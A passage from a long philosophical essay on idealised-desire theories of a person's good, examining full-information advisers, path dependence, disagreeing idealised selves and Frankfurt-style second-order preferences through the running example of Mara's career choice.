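Even if these problems can be solved, Rosati asks why the actual person should care what the advisor wants for her. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, so learning that her informed self wants something for her ought to motivate her at least a little. Norlin uses the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults to show why it might not. Her advisor must have empathy to understand how much this upsets them, and may therefore want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy,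 learning this may move her no more than it would move someone who hates chocolate to learn that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order chocolate pie.

Railton's advice model doesn't help with the case of the tactless woman. Her advisor already considers what to want for her as she is, and she doesn't share the concern behind the advice.

According to Shemmer, Rosati imagines the actual person objecting that the informed one is "not really her". Rosati doesn't regard this as decisive, because the informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided it addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a wider view. She worries more that becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that we couldn't rule out repugnant new traits. If one of Mara's possible lives was a successful career in fraud, an advisor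 who had lived it might have picked up a contempt for honest people.

Sarch (2011) disputes the argument's premise that nothing can be good for a person in itself unless she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this premise and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, the tactless woman's indifference doesn't show that her advisor is wrong. But subjectivists can't easily use this reply, because if Mara's good need not be anything she could care about, they lose one of their main reasons for basing it on her desires.

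Beaulieu (1997) offers a reply that suits them better. Rosati complains that full-information theories can't help a person decide what kind of person to be, because they identify her with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are part of her motivation. If the tactless woman wishes she were a better friend, the advice to hold her tongue appeals to something she already cares about, but this reply gives her no reason to take the advice if she has no such wish.

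Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. Mara cared enough about the facts to ring the expedition, so she would probably listen to someone who knew about the desk. She might be much less willing to defer to someone whose character had been remade by living three whole lives.

### Settling for less than everything

Norlin is right that Rosati's 1995 arguments apply only where "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. He thinks Rosati might accept a theory in which it means everything the person is capable of knowing. That now looks too hopeful, because Rosati later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

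Fumagalli abandons the demanding version as "extreme (and untenable)". He defends a theory based on the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgment. Information comes in degrees, and how much is enough can depend on the person and the choice. Mara might spend two weeks with the expedition and a month at the laboratory, and talk to people who have left the city firm.

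This standard doesn't require Mara to live three lives, lose her memory or acquire incompatible personalities, and she wouldn't become so used to perfection that her own life seemed worthless. Sobel's objections about sequence, amnesia, madness and death therefore apply only to a literal reading of full information, as does Rosati's argument that the advisor is impossible. The two weeks with the expedition might still affect how Mara judges the month at the laboratory, but with visits this short she can use precautions like the ice cream tasters', such as a break between visits or a second look.

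A reasonably well-informed Mara could still rank the jobs differently at thirty and at sixty, and the doctor's choice of words could still sway her. Rosati's question about authority is less pressing because Mara is recognisably herself after a few visits, but she could ask why a preference formed during a homesick fortnight should count. She also can't learn from a month's trial how she would feel after ten years had changed her, so when a choice would change her that much, her informed preference is partly a guess.

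Shemmer's attempt to rescue Railton's theory shows a drawback of the modest standard. He argues that an informed self could reasonably want the actual self to want only what it could justify with information it could reliably convey. He thinks this version escapes Sobel's and Rosati's objection but no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by a person's good. Suppose Mara would come to love solitude overseas, but nobody could get her to understand this beforehand. On the restricted view, the solitude isn't part of her good, even if she would later call it the best thing that ever happened to her. A defender could reply that modestly informed preferences determine what it is sensible for Mara to choose, not what is good for her. They would then give her a usable method, but the theory would no longer explain what makes one life better for her than another.

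## Which idealised self counts when several disagree?

The order in which a person receives even modest information may affect what she ends up wanting. Suppose two books bear on Mara's choice. One is a memoir by a nurse who sat with dying patients, and who warns that clever people use talk of a calling to excuse themselves from their families. The other is by a field biologist, who warns that families use guilt to keep people from their best work. Neither book contains a false statement, but each gives its reader a reason to discount the other. The biologist's chapters on vocation will look like excuses to Mara if she reads the nurse's book first, and the nurse's bedside scenes will look like an appeal to guilt if she reads the biologist's first.

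Suppose Mara's concerns for family and vocation each start with a strength of 5. A book adds 3 to the concern it favours if she reads it with an open mind, but only 1 if she has learned to distrust it.

| Order of reading | Family | Vocation | Preferred job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, then biologist | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 | A (local laboratory) |
| Biologist, then nurse | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | B (overseas research) |

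Philosophers call this path dependence. The two versions of Mara have read the same pages in different orders and know the same facts, but they want different lives. Rereading won't help, because each is already persuaded. Telling them that the order mattered won't help either, because each can reply that the other order would have misled her.

If Mara were ignoring evidence, such as how often expeditions lead to discoveries, a defender of idealisation might rightly say that an ideal reasoner wouldn't dismiss one book because of a warning in another. But these books mainly change how much she cares about things, and a subjectivist has no independent measure of how much each book should have moved her.

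Carlsmith raises this problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, but claims only that such disagreements seem possible. In ordinary life, chance often changes people's values on a smaller scale. He imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Nobody knows how much these chance events would still matter if a person eventually read and experienced everything. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, and perhaps nearly all of them lead to the same preferences. If they don't, the theory has to specify which reader's preferences count.

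### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to settle the details of an idealisation procedure: independently of the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealised attitudes. He finds problems with each.

If the idealising procedure didn't depend on Mara's attitudes, nobody could accuse her of picking it to suit herself. Carlsmith thinks full information is the most plausible candidate for such a procedure, but it doesn't determine which book she should read first. Many proposals therefore add more. One is to run many copies of the person, who argue, trade, bet and vote. Somebody then has to decide whether the copies need a majority or a consensus, and whether they can buy each other's votes. Carlsmith doubts that we could identify the best rules without already taking a view about what matters. We could discover that the copies would send Mara home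 under one set of rules and overseas under another, but discoveries like this wouldn't show which set was ideal.

Perhaps Mara should instead use whichever procedure she actually endorses. Subjectivists should like this idea, since it lets her own attitudes govern how she improves them. But she may be as torn about methods as she is about the jobs. Carlsmith compares telling her to resolve this by the best method to telling a group divided over voting procedures to vote on them using the best procedure. We could observe which method she picks, but her choice might depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather or her breakfast.

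If she does have a settled view, it becomes immune to criticism. Suppose a sect member sincerely thinks he should settle every question by consulting only the founder's writings. If his endorsement makes this the right procedure for him, he can't be mistaken in using it, however little he learns about the world. Outsiders will want to tell him that he wouldn't choose this method if he were better informed.

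That reply appeals to his idealised attitudes, which we can't identify until we have chosen a way to idealise him. We can't break this circle by accepting any procedure that would lead the person to endorse that same procedure, because this test eliminates only procedures that people regret having undergone. The Mara who read the nurse first is glad she did, because it taught her to see through excuses, and the Mara who read the biologist first is just as glad, so both orders pass.

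Carlsmith also considers mixing actual and idealised attitudes, but then someone has to choose the mixture. Mara can still rule out some procedures, such as a blow to the head, but his argument leaves her without a way to choose among the reasonable ones unless she relies on attitudes that may conflict just as her concerns do.

### Galaxy Joe

Even a single idealised self might not deserve Mara's trust. No human brain could hold every relevant fact, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows the ordinary Joe his favourite world, where complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but admits it probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies.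 When he leans towards the puppies, galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

By assumption, ordinary Joe would agree that the mirrors are better if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. An idealising subjectivist who accepts that procedure must therefore say that the mirrors are better for ordinary Joe. But ordinary Joe lacks most of his usual grounds for trusting an adviser. When Mara listens to someone who has worked overseas, she can follow some of their reasons and recognise concerns she shares. Ordinary Joe can't do either with galaxy Joe, so he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has come to have alien values.

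Idealisation could also start with a dog. With enough added knowledge and intelligence, Fido could become a vast mind with views about everything. But few owners deciding whether to have him put down would think the answer depended on that mind's preferences. Carlsmith asks what makes human beings different.

A defender might compare ordinary Joe to a child who should defer to her parents about vaccination even though she can't understand their reasons. But other adults can check those reasons, and almost any way of growing up would lead the child to value her health. Only galaxy Joe can appreciate the mirrors, and a slightly different course of improvement might have produced a galaxy Joe who found them dull. Distance from the actual person is therefore most damaging when it comes with path dependence. If every route led to the mirrors, ordinary Joe would have better reason to suspect that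 he was missing something.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader proposed approaching idealisation in small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next. Carlsmith agreed that deferring to this process was reasonable. It would at least deal with obvious problems such as exhaustion, haste and ignorance. The reader conceded that a simple version loses its value after a few steps, when the urgent problems are gone and the hard choices between procedures remain. Small steps can also add up, as they do for the drinker with the thousand cups of coffee, so the first self might be horrified by the last even if each self approved the next.

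### Why there are so many idealised selves

In *Too Many Cooks* (2022), the philosopher Alex Horne argues that subjectivists should expect idealised selves to disagree. He is replying to Joshua Gert, who suggests that subjectivism leaves people with fewer ties between reasons than theories of objective value do. Objective values may have no common measure, but desires more plausibly differ along a single scale of strength. So if reasons depend on desires, it should usually be clear which reasons are strongest.

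Horne thinks idealisation undermines this advantage. It removes some options, such as becoming a famous athlete for someone who would find the training dull and the publicity frightening. But it also adds options, such as eating pineapple for someone who has never tasted it but would love it. Someone with no interest in Morris dancing might find that the local troupe filled a gap in his life that he hadn't noticed. Once we count everything people would want if they knew what it was like, the list of good lives becomes very long.

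Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, rich experiences and close relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. Believers in objective value might accept all four lives, but they would reject a fifth in which Greenie becomes a violent eco-terrorist, because they think there are objective reasons not to kill people. Horne argues that subjectivists can't appeal to such reasons, so they must accept the fifth life too if an idealised Greenie would find terrorism meaningful and love her comrades. Subjectivists may therefore face more indeterminacy than believers in objective value.

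Imagining one idealised Greenie rather than several makes little difference. A single adviser who could appreciate all these lives might find them equally attractive and so have no advice. If Rosati is right that no single mind could appreciate them all, Greenie has several idealised selves who give different advice. The conservationist and the marine biologist would probably get along, but the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would be appalled by the terrorist.

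So far, each idealised Greenie has all of Greenie's desires but satisfies them to different degrees. Horne doubts that idealisation must preserve them all. The banker might ruin her health but do so much for the environment that the loss seems worthwhile. If a large gain on one desire can make up for frustrating another, it may also make up for losing the other desire. This would add many more acceptable selves, including some who care about only a few things.

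### Simplicity and closeness

Subjectivists might try to select one of these selves by adding a condition, such as having the simplest or most elegant system of values, just as scientists choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Horne replies with a dilemma. If simplicity matters whatever Greenie thinks of it, subjectivists have introduced the kind of objective value they reject. If simplicity is instead part of what it means to be idealised, every idealised self already has as much of it as the definition requires, so it can't break a tie among them.

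The second half of this reply seems too quick. A subjectivist could define the idealised self as the one with the simplest values, so that any less simple candidate fails to qualify. Horne answers that this definition needs an argument that one self will usually have the simplest values, and the richness of the process doesn't guarantee that. It is also unclear why Greenie should want simple values. The self with the simplest values might be the eco-terrorist, who devotes everything to one cause.

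Closeness to the present self looks more promising. Mara has a special concern for her own values because they are hers, and advice from someone who shares most of them is less likely to seem alien. But closeness is hard to measure. We could count the values an idealised self keeps, or consider how strong they are, how long Mara has held them or how many of her other values depend on them. An idealised self who gives up Mara's interest in money and one who gives up her interest in research might be equally close to her.

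Horne also rejects the idea that an idealised self has more authority if it is closer to the actual person. People idealise because their present desires rest on ignorance and confusion, so it would be odd to favour the idealised self whose desires are most like the present ones. He adds that no idealised self is more truly the person than another, since each is that person with full information and no errors in reasoning. Someone who starts out badly confused may have to change a great deal to reach that state.

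That is persuasive where closeness means keeping mistakes. But suppose two candidates have corrected all Mara's mistakes, and one has also lost Mara's love of music, a change unrelated to any mistake. Mara could reasonably prefer the one who kept it. Closeness can therefore count against pointless changes, though it won't usually single out one self.

### Letting the selves vote

Horne considers two ways to handle having many idealised selves. In one, which he calls the democratic solution, the selves vote and the actual person should do whatever wins. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) similarly treats choices that affect a person's changing selves as a matter of aggregating those selves.

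Horne expects a vote to favour moderate options. Greenie's other selves would probably give the terrorist little support, while many of them could accept marine biology. Some voting rules will produce ties or other awkward results, but he is fairly confident that a suitable rule exists. Idealised voters could handle a complicated ballot, since they know their own preferences and can compute the result at once.

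He objects that a vote would cut people off from their reasons in two ways. First, Greenie can't work out how a large number of perfectly informed selves would vote, so she would rarely know what she had reason to do. Second, even if she learned the result, it might not motivate her. The selves who voted for marine biology could have done so for entirely different, even incompatible, reasons, so the result might not express any outlook she could recognise as her own. Subjectivism attracted people partly because it was supposed to connect reasons with motives, and a narrow majority among imagined selves seems unlikely to provide that connection.

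He doesn't think this objection is decisive, because a person might be moved by learning that nearly every well-informed version of herself would advise against a job. The objection is stronger when the vote is close, which is also when Greenie most needs help.

### Choosing a trustee

Horne prefers what he calls the trusteeship solution. Suppose, impossibly, that the actual person could survey all her idealised selves, each with a coherent outlook and a plan for her life, and choose one to trust. She then has reason to do whatever that self would want her to do.

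Unlike a delegate, who only carries out instructions, Mara's trustee has to serve her interests as it understands them, so it can overrule her present wishes. But it has this authority only because Mara would choose it. Her choice also covers more than a single action. Earlier she only compared three jobs, but now she sees how each job fits into a whole outlook and decides which of the people with these outlooks she would like to become.

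Horne argues that even if Mara may choose any trustee, she can go wrong by switching between them, because her idealised selves change as she does. Suppose she chooses the self who favours the local laboratory, so she moves near her parent and turns down the expedition. A month later she starts following the advice of the self who favoured going overseas. That advice was meant for someone who had made no commitment. A new idealised self might still tell her to go, but only after taking into account the broken commitment and the cost of moving. If no idealised self would now send her overseas, she is making a mistake.

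A more serious worry is that the actual Mara seems the wrong person to make the choice. She needed idealising because she was ignorant, confused and easily swayed, yet she now has the final say. Horne replies that idealisation was meant to exclude options such as drinking the petrol, and that it has done so, since every remaining option has the support of a fully informed and coherent self. Choosing among them is a different task, which he thinks we can leave to the actual person.

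This reply works only if Mara sees the candidates accurately. She might choose the overseas self because she imagines it doing field research, when that self knows the post is desk work and values it for other reasons. She would then repeat the original mistake, because she would be trusting someone she misunderstands. Horne can stipulate that she is shown each self as it really is. But full information was so demanding largely because it required understanding unfamiliar lives from the inside, and a Mara who could do that for ten lives would already be partly idealised. The order in which she met the candidates might also affect her choice, as the order of the two books did.

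Moods cause a similar problem. Mara might entrust herself to the devoted daughter after visiting the hospital, but to the prosperous city worker after getting a rent bill. Horne accepts that his solution settles what she has reason to do only if there is a definite answer about which self she would choose, and there may be none for someone as torn as Mara.

So the old errors can return, but they can do less harm because Mara, whatever her mood, can choose only among selves who have corrected their mistakes. How reassuring this is depends on who those selves are. Horne allows that Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and suddenly feel that this was what she had been looking for all along. If she felt that way only because she had just watched a film about an oil spill, watching the film would have given her reason to blow up power stations.

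The trusteeship solution also shares a weakness with the vote, since an actual person can't survey all her idealised selves or count their ballots. Horne replies that subjectivists never meant idealisation to be a method of deciding, and that people already do something similar when they pick role models, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it. These examples show an advantage over voting, because Mara is likely to care about the answer when she asks what sort of person she wants to be.

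### Might the selves agree after all?

Much of this difficulty would disappear if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. Perhaps the order of the books matters for a year, but after a thousand more books the two Maras agree. Carlsmith treats this as an open empirical question, though in the discussion of his essay he guessed that the values individuals end up with would be fairly sensitive to where they started. Nobody can run the experiment, so defenders of convergence sometimes argue that all informed minds would reason their way to the same ends.

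The philosopher Sharon Street tests that claim with ideally coherent eccentrics, imaginary agents with bizarre values, full information and no inconsistency. Street is a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, if there are any, don't depend on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. In Street's version, people's reasons are those they would recognise if they made their present judgments about reasons coherent, so an eccentric whose judgments are already coherent has the reasons those judgments recognise, however bizarre.

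She defends this in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), whose title refers to a case devised by Derek Parfit. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

Most people think something must be wrong with a man who doesn't care now about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, which argues that very intelligent minds might not be free to have just any goal, claims that a fully rational version of him would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and so would care about all his days equally. But the man already knows that Tuesday's pain will feel just as bad. He needs some further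 reason to care about it now, and if that reason doesn't come from anything he already values, it looks like the kind of independent normative fact that subjectivists deny.

His indifference may still conflict with his other attitudes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's readings of the case, on which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled a painful operation. His earlier selves are then in conflict with his Tuesday self, because they arrange for it to suffer in their place. The paper objects that such a sudden change complicates the example, and urges another reading. If his preferences do change at midnight, an idealisation procedure would have to take account of the Tuesday self's protests. It might remove the indifference, but only by giving that self a say in what the others choose.

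Other eccentrics avoid this complication. Street also discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, and Carlsmith mentions agents who want only to maximise suffering or to eat bricks. It sounds wrong to say that Caligula *should* torture people. According to a commenter on the blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply is that we need to put such linguistic intuitions aside. They may reflect how we use the word "should", and they don't show that Caligula has missed any fact. Carlsmith thinks it fairly clear that idealising subjectivists must accept at least some eccentrics of this kind.

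If they do, they can't argue that information and coherence lead every mind to the same values. Mara's idealised selves may still agree, because they all start from one person with ordinary human attachments. But that agreement would come from Mara's psychology, and another person's idealised selves might remain divided.

### What partial agreement can settle

Mara may not need her idealised selves to agree about everything. Suppose she gets a fourth offer, D, which is worse than the overseas post on all three of her concerns. Suppose also that three of her idealised selves read the same two books in different ways.

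| How she read the books | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, then biologist | A | C | B | D |
| Biologist, then nurse | B | A | C | D |
| Alternating chapters | A | B | C | D |

All three prefer A to C and put D last, but they disagree about how B compares with A and with C. If Mara accepts only their unanimous verdicts, she can rule out the city job and the fourth offer, but she still has to choose between the laboratory and the expedition. Her partial ranking can't contain a circle, because each of the three rankings is transitive and she keeps only what they share.

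Carlsmith thinks such agreement could provide much of what people want from idealisation. Hardly any version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so either would be a mistake for him even if his idealised selves disagreed about much else. He might also reasonably prefer a world designed by any one of them to one he designed himself without further reflection. Similarly, people who are unsure which voting procedure is best can still unanimously reject one that makes them all lose horribly.

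However, adding one more self can break the unanimity. Suppose a fourth idealised Mara came to love money and ranks the jobs C, A, B, D. The group no longer agrees that A is better than C, so the city job is back in contention and only D is excluded. If an eccentric fifth self likes D, nothing is excluded. Mara could ignore rare or extreme selves and go by what most of the selves think, but then she must decide how to count them. If each reading order produces a separate self, the selves produced by a hundred trivial variations on one order could outvote all the others. She would also need a reason to regard an extreme self as faulty, even though by assumption it has made no error.

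Still, this is a better response to disagreement than searching for one perfect self. It gives Mara firm advice only where the choice of procedure makes little difference. The options it leaves unranked will probably be among those she finds hardest to compare.

### Choices that create values

Carlsmith argues that people must eventually fill such gaps themselves. He gives the example of someone who thinks she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, by her own principle, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her present situation. But she would try to do what she should, so she is back to asking what she should do, and she will get no further until she simply decides.

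Carlsmith borrows terms from the philosopher Ruth Chang to contrast passive and active ethics. A passive agent always tries to match an existing standard, even if that standard is only her own idealised self. Carlsmith thinks subjectivists also need room for active choices, which help make the agent someone with particular values. On this view, the two books can show Mara two people she might become, and it is up to her to become one of them.

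He still finds idealised selves useful as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see how other lives go, but is no cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost making copies, building institutions and eventually founding a civilisation. As its members become stranger, he trusts them less, and it becomes less meaningful to ask whether they have gone wrong. He could still decide to defer to them, but he would then be creating a standard for himself rather than discovering one that already existed.

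Carlsmith extends this freedom to cases where the idealised selves agree. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only another fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

One objection is that such choices are arbitrary. If nothing makes the local laboratory better for Mara than the expedition before she commits herself, she might as well toss a coin. Horne thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between breakfast cereals but absurdly casual for choosing between lives. The way people hold ideals strengthens the objection. Buss says in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency* that to internalise an ideal is to assume that it really is a good way to be. If Mara believed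 that being a devoted daughter was good for her only because she had just chosen it, she would struggle to make that assumption.

Carlsmith could reply that Mara's love for her parent is already a reason to stay, and that her choice gives this reason a weight it didn't have before. But she could equally have given that weight to her love of research, which is a reason to leave, so the reply doesn't explain why she should favour one over the other. He also suggests that creative choices differ from those of Buridan's ass because they don't leave the chooser indifferent. The donkey would gladly swap its haystack for the other one, whereas Mara, once committed, would not swap her life near her parent for one overseas. That is a real difference, but a brainwashed person wouldn't want to change back either. Mara's case is better in other ways, since nobody has deceived her and she can reconsider.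 Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary, though he is moderately optimistic that subjectivists can find one.

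## Can second-order preferences settle the conflict?

Mara may already have a non-arbitrary basis for choosing between the two lives. The city salary attracts her, but she has a second-order preference: she would prefer not to act on that attraction. On one proposal, a person whose wants conflict should act on the want she wants to act on. Mara would then need only a view about which of her concerns should move her, not advice from an idealised self.

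### The unwilling addict and the wanton

The proposal draws on Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson (1982) reprints in *Free Will*. Frankfurt was explaining free will, not how to rank options, but his account gives one of two conflicting desires a special status. He imagines two drug addicts who have the same physical craving and cannot resist it, though both may also want to refrain. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He has both desires but sides with the desire to refrain, so when he gives in, it makes sense for him to say that a force other than his own made him take the drug.

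The other addict doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt calls such an agent a wanton, and counts very young children and all non-human animals as wantons too. The wanton addict may be intelligent and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants the craving to move him.

The unwilling addict sides with one of his desires and wants it to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A person can also have a second-order desire without a volition, by wanting to have a desire but not wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, while having no wish to take it and making sure that he can't.

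Suppose the overseas post is field research, so that comparing the jobs by majority produces a cycle. Mara doesn't want money to move her, so she sets aside her concern for security. This rules out the city job, because the local laboratory is better on both remaining concerns. But the laboratory is still better than the overseas post for family, and worse for vocation. To choose between them, she would need another volition, about whether love of her parent or love of research should move her. But she may want to be a devoted daughter just as much as she wants to be a devoted scientist.

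Frankfurt recognised that second-order desires can conflict in this way. He thought someone who can't resolve such a conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition. She may be unable to act, or may look on helplessly while one desire or the other determines what she does.

### Ranking whole rankings

The unwilling addict only has to side with one of two desires, but someone with more options can compare complete rankings of those options. Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974) proposed a formal treatment of such comparisons. It models people like the unwilling addict as having preferences they would prefer not to have.

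A smoker called John shows how this works. Let S stand for smoking, N for not smoking, and ≻ for "is preferred to". John's two rankings are:

First order: S ≻ N

Second order: (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

The second line means that John would rather prefer not smoking than prefer smoking. It doesn't contradict the first, because the first compares two actions and the second compares two rankings of those actions. If the second line has authority, it selects N ≻ S, and John should put away the cigarette he is about to light. He doesn't currently act on that ranking, so an observer who inferred his preferences only from his behaviour would miss it.

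The economist Amartya Sen made a similar proposal in *Rational Fools* (1977), which criticises the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Mara acts from sympathy if her parent's loneliness makes her miserable and she moves home to relieve her own distress. If she would move home even though it left her worse off, she acts from commitment. A single ranking that is supposed to describe both her interests and her choices can't easily represent commitment.

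John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen saw this as an advance but objected that it gives a person no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He therefore suggested that people express their moral judgments by ranking the rankings.

There are six ways to rank Mara's three jobs without ties. Perhaps she thinks the best ranking would be A, B, C, but can't bring herself to hold it. She might still regard A, C, B as better than C, B, A and try to move towards it. She couldn't tell from an ideal ranking alone which of the others came closer. But she now has to order six rankings rather than three jobs, and there are 720 ways to do it. Her preferences among the jobs don't determine which order is right. Sen meant rankings of rankings to express moral judgments, so they can help Mara only once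 she has made some.

### Does John really prefer to smoke?

John's two rankings are harder to combine than they look. Suppose he prefers smoking, all things considered. If he came to prefer not smoking, he would stop, which he now ranks as worse than continuing. So if he judges preferences by what they would lead him to do, he should want to keep the preference he has.

John could still object to it if he cared about more than the outcome. *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. On that definition, someone who would rather prefer x to y values willingly giving up y for x. John might like the idea of being a person who cheerfully turns down a cigarette, apart from the benefit to his lungs.

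More often, probably, a smoker like John doesn't prefer smoking all things considered. He has a strong craving that he usually gives in to, but he thinks it would be better not to smoke. His second-order preference is then consistent with his total preference and conflicts only with the craving. But then he could just say that he thinks smoking is the worse option, and it is unclear what ranking his preferences adds.

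### Revising either level

The psychologist Keith Stanovich is more concerned with making first-order and second-order preferences consistent than with which should take priority. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), he calls this consistency "rational integration", a term he takes from Robert Nozick. People can seek it because they can step back from a desire and evaluate it. Stanovich separates this ability from the motive to use it, since someone may be able to criticise his own goals but never feel any need to.

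Stanovich thinks a third-order judgment can help when the two levels conflict. John can ask whether he prefers his preference for smoking or his wish to be without it. If he favours the wish, he has more reason to join a quitting programme, see his doctor and stay out of smoky bars. If he favours the preference for smoking, he probably won't take these steps, and over time he may stop wishing he were different. Either way, all three levels could end up in agreement.

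Stanovich criticises philosophers for treating the highest level of preference a person reaches as the true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Any plank may turn out to be rotten, including the one they are standing on. A person's higher-order judgments can likewise be unsound, for example if they come from ideas that spread easily but harm the people who hold them.

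Stanovich suggests that an unresolved conflict between first-order and second-order preferences can make the first-order ones unstable, so that a person's choices depend more on how someone presents the options. He offers this as one reason why people sometimes violate the axioms of decision theory more than bees do. This instability gives John some reason to resolve his conflict, but not specifically by quitting, because a contented smoker is as well integrated as a contented non-smoker. Francene likewise had a reason to break her circle, but not to break it at any particular point.

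### Only another desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, denies that second-order desires have any special authority. He points out that second-order volitions are themselves "simply desires", so adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without showing which should prevail. Mara wants to be near her parent, to do research and to be financially secure. If she also wants not to be moved by money, she has a fourth want. Someone who had such a want but didn't care whether it prevailed would be a wanton about her second-order desires.

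An agent could try to give her second-order desire authority by forming a third-order desire to act on it. But then we can ask what gives the third-order desire its authority, and then ask the same about a fourth-order desire. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, because a decisive commitment leaves no further questions at any higher level. For example, someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work needn't ask whether he wants to want this.

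Watson calls the answer arbitrary if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to consider preferences of any higher order. If it means something more, then her commitment settles the conflict, and a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. Mara can commit herself to working at the laboratory without first committing herself to one of her desires.

### Wholeheartedness

According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt admitted in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". There he compared such commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the result forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. Similarly, a person is wholehearted about a desire when she backs it without reservation,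 expecting that further reflection wouldn't change her mind.

This gives Mara a reasonable place to stop, but it may not give her the right answer. Her confidence in a sum is worth having because the sum has a correct total whether or not she is confident. But if only her own attitudes make one concern weightier than another, her confidence that she won't change her mind is only a prediction about herself. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, roughly the absence of any urge to change one's state, but a person can also lose that urge because she is worn out. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later attempts stop the regress, but argues that they don't give sufficient grounds for personhood, which Frankfurt had wanted the theory to explain.

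It also isn't obvious that Mara ought to be wholehearted. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that this ideal treats ambivalence and conflict as defects of character and action. It proposes instead an ideal of humility, on which the self is multiple and people can learn from loss. Mara could take the laboratory job and regret giving up the expedition for years. Her regret might show only that she understood what she gave up. So becoming wholehearted can be a sign that she has finished deliberating, but she hasn't necessarily deliberated badly if it never happens.

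### Valuing and wanting

Watson replaces the two levels with two sources of motivation. People value some things, meaning that they judge them good or worth pursuing, and this judgment itself motivates them. They also have appetites, passions and habits that motivate them regardless of what they judge good. The furious squash player wants to hit her opponent but sees nothing good in it. Watson's other example is a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child. Neither woman gives her urge any positive weight in deciding what to do, so it isn't merely outweighed by stronger considerations.

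On this view, people normally begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Once Mara judges that the laboratory job is best, she has reason to want to act on her desire for it. Her second-order volition then follows from her judgment about the jobs and has whatever authority that judgment has. The view also explains John's wish to lose his craving, which makes sense if he judges that smoking is bad for him.

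Watson says that a person's values are roughly the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Guilt at the thought of moving away from her family isn't a value in this sense if she feels it only because of how her relatives brought her up and doesn't now judge that she ought to stay. Such guilt is as independent of her judgment as hunger is. Mara should therefore ask how much of her concern for her family is a value and how much is guilt of this kind. If most of it is guilt, the case for the expedition is stronger than her feelings suggest.

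Suppose Mara finds that she values both her parent and her research. Watson's distinction can't help her further. He acknowledges that a person may have ultimate conflicts among her values and not know what to do. He also admits that a desire can temporarily distort a person's judgment, so that she thinks something worthwhile only for as long as she wants it. Mara's values are therefore hard to identify on the evening after a hospital visit, when what she wants may be affecting what she thinks worthwhile.

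### Policies about reasons

Michael Bratman looks for authority in the way people organise their lives over time. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the observation that adults reflect on their motives, form plans and policies, and see themselves as agents who persist through long projects. Some of these policies are about what to treat as a reason when deliberating and how much weight to give it. Mara might decide to count salary as a reason for taking a job only up to the amount that covers her bills and her parent's.

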